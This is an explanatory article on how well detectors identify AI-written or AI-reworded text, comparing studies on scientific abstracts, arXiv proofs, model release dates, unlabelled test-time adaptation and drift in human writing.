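The PNAS study covers English abstracts from one journal, all edited before publication. Its AI texts are all human abstracts that a model reworded, not texts that a model wrote from a prompt. Reworded text is harder for most detectors to identify, so they would probably fail less on abstracts written from a title alone.

Detection also depends on the kind of rewording. Nakajima and Mizuno repeated the experiment on 500 abstracts with two simpler prompts, in which they gave the model the original text and asked for the rewrite in one step. The table shows the share of rewrites caught by detectors trained on the version under test and, for the two difficult versions, by detectors trained only on earlier versions.

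| Prompt | Own version, median of 23 | GPT-5: own version / predecessors | Muse-Glimmer: own version / predecessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, through bullet points | 97.3% | 99.0% / 10.2% | 84.6% / 2.6% |
| Rewrite in academic language | 88.1% | 93.7% / 5.8% | 77.1% / 15.3% |
| Improve clarity and coherence | 75.9% | 95.1% / 7.9% | 75.3% / 7.1% |

The collapse occurs with every prompt, so the bullet points don't explain it. But text is harder to detect when the prompt asks for improved clarity, the request closest to what many scientists actually make, even if the detector was trained on the right model. Part of the drop from the main experiment's 99.9% comes from the smaller training set of only about 400 papers.

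*SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) gives some evidence about text that a model writes itself. Huang and colleagues removed single passages, some of them ordinary paragraphs and some proofs, from mathematical arXiv papers submitted between 2019 and 2021, and had 15 models write the missing passage from the rest of the paper. Two versions of Pangram received the passages by the five most advanced models as LaTeX source, the typesetting code in which mathematicians write, and the table shows how many each version caught. The last row is for a classifier that Huang and colleagues trained on passages by the same 15 models.

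| Detector | Prose | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2, its own labels | 58.1% | 13.4% |
| Pangram 3.3.2, threshold reset to 0.1% FPR | 74.2% | 36.8% |
| Pangram 4, its own labels | 79.7% | 36.3% |
| Pangram 4, threshold reset to 0.1% FPR | 90.8% | 87.5% |
| Classifier trained on this kind of text, 0.1% FPR | 95.7% | 93.8% |

Pangram 4 is clearly better than its predecessor, which fits a product that improves as its developers add newer data. Resetting its threshold showed that its scores separated most machine-written proofs from human ones. The standard threshold was too strict for this material and classified nearly two-thirds of the machine-written proofs as human. Something similar may have happened on the PNAS abstracts, where Pangram's FPR was 0.02%, compared with 1% for the researchers' own detectors. The researchers did not reset Pangram's threshold, so their figures show how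 it performs with its own settings and probably understate how well its scores could separate human from machine text. The reset by Huang and colleagues has a weakness, because they had only 3,000 human passages, so a threshold at 0.1% FPR depends on just three of them.

### Does a later release date make text harder to detect?

Nakajima and Mizuno's results suggest that newer models are harder to detect only because the detectors haven't been trained on their text. When trained on the matching version, their detectors caught between 97.4% and 100% of every version's rewrites, including the newest.

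An earlier study, *LLMTrace* (Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues, 2025), reached much the same conclusion in a different way. Tolstykh and colleagues built a large English and Russian collection and trained two detectors to mark which passages of a mixed text a model had written. One detector's F1 rose by 0.11 for each year of model release date, and the other showed no significant trend. But the oldest models in the test set were also small open ones that were rare in the training data, and the researchers conclude that release date had no visible effect once model size and training data were taken into account. They add that a clean test would compare models of similar size and openness, which their data did not allow. More than 90% of the mixed test texts came from OpenAI and Google models, and only 32 came from models with up to eight billion parameters.

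Tolstykh and colleagues also removed whole model families from the training data of a classifier that labels complete texts. At 1% FPR, the classifier caught 93.2% of the texts by Llama 3.3 without any Llama in its training, compared with 93.4% with it. For a Mistral model the figures were 84.6% and 85.9%, and for a DeepSeek model 94.7% and 94.1%. These changes are far smaller than the drop at GPT-5 because the classifier had still seen other companies' models from the same period, and the PNAS study found that detection carries over well between those. The DeepSeek test was easier still, because that model is a version of Alibaba's Qwen trained on DeepSeek's output, and other Qwen models stayed in the training data. Leaving out a family is therefore a poor test of how a detector will handle the next generation.

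Other evidence suggests that text from newer models is harder to detect. *Almost AI, Almost Human*, a 2025 study of AI-polished writing, reports that detectors flagged 45% of human texts after Llama 2 had polished them very lightly, but only 25% to 32% after DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o or Llama 3 had done so. The paper attributes this to newer models writing more like people. Better models may also follow a request for minimal changes more faithfully and so leave more of the human text unchanged.

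*Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) describes a test in which language models from three generations judged texts by all three. The middle generation's accuracy fell from about 62% on texts by the two older generations to 58% on texts by the newest. Averaged over all the judges, accuracy was 80% on texts by Llama 3.3 70B and 72.8% on texts by Claude Opus 4.7, the hardest source model to detect. But the newest generation was also by far the most accurate judge, so detection improved along with the source models. For now, detectors that are kept up to date seem to lose little of their ability to detect text from new models, but those that aren't can lose almost all of it.

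### Learning from the texts under test

A detector can be retrained on a new model only after the model's release, because someone first has to produce labelled examples from it. Ren and colleagues propose *test-time adaptation*, which adapts the detector using the submitted texts, without labels. The method relies on machine texts resembling each other. A single abstract by an unfamiliar model may look human to a detector, but among thousands of submissions the abstracts by that model form a recognisable group.

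Their main method, from a family called positive-unlabelled learning, needs a set of texts known to be human and a batch of new submissions whose authorship nobody knows:

1. Train a classifier to tell the known human texts from the batch.
2. Estimate what share of the batch is human. Suppose that 10% of the known human texts get a very high "human" score, and that 6% of the batch does. If machine texts never score that high, the batch is about 60% human.
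3. Set aside the 60% of the batch that looks most human, and treat the rest as machine-written.
4. Train the classifier again with these provisional labels, and repeat.

Ren and colleagues tested this on single sentences from arXiv abstracts and on machine rewrites of them, using DistilBERT, a small relative of RoBERTa. An ordinary classifier nearly always detected more than 89% of the machine sentences from the model it was trained on, but one trained on Llama 3.3 70B detected only 55% of those from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The adapted classifier performed nearly as well as, and sometimes better than, a classifier trained on labelled text from the model being detected. Training one takes about 20 minutes on a single graphics processor.

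This method suits a conference or publisher better than a teacher because it needs a large batch with enough text from the new model. The result for one manuscript also depends on what other people submitted, which would be awkward to defend in a misconduct hearing. The experiments classify a sentence as machine-written when its estimated probability exceeds 0.5, and they don't measure how many machine texts the method catches at 1% FPR, the condition under which the PNAS detectors failed.

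Another weakness of step 1 is that any difference between the batch and the known human texts, including new topics and new habits among human authors, can be treated as a sign of machine writing.

### Drift in human writing

Detector developers' human examples mostly predate ChatGPT, and people's writing keeps changing. Ren and colleagues could not measure how this affects detectors on current writing, because nobody can be sure that enough of it is human. Instead, they pretended that chatbots had spread after 2010. They trained detectors on human abstracts from 2010 and tested them on abstracts from each year up to 2020, all of which were certainly human.

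The ordinary classifier mislabelled 14.1% of the human sentences from 2010 as machine-written, and 26.6% of those from 2020. A widely used method that estimates the machine-written share of a collection from word frequencies gave 2.3% for 2010 and 15.1% for 2020, although the true share was practically zero.

To address this problem, Ren and colleagues reversed their method. They used machine text as the known class, because anyone can generate more of it, and let the classifier learn current human writing from the unlabelled batch. It recognised 90.2% of human sentences from 2010 and 89.8% of those from 2020. This accuracy is much steadier, but the reversed method still flags about one human sentence in ten and was worse than the original at catching machine text.

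Drift also affects the thresholds in the PNAS study, which Nakajima and Mizuno set on abstracts from 2009 to 2018. Their test abstracts come from the same years, so the false-positive rate stayed at 1%. A journal that used such a threshold on manuscripts from 2026 might flag more than 1% of human authors. It is hard to say how much more, because the figures from Ren and colleagues are for single sentences and a small classifier, and whole abstracts give a detector more evidence.

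A large and varied training set seems to have limited the damage so far. Ren and colleagues trained classifiers on abstracts from 2020 and estimated AI use in 2023 and 2025. Their ordinary classifiers found an increase more than three times as large as their adapted one did, while Pangram 3.3.2 came close to the adapted estimate. Keeping such a training set current will cost more each year, because developers would have to pay people to write under conditions that rule out a chatbot. Text written for pay also differs from what students and scientists write on their own.
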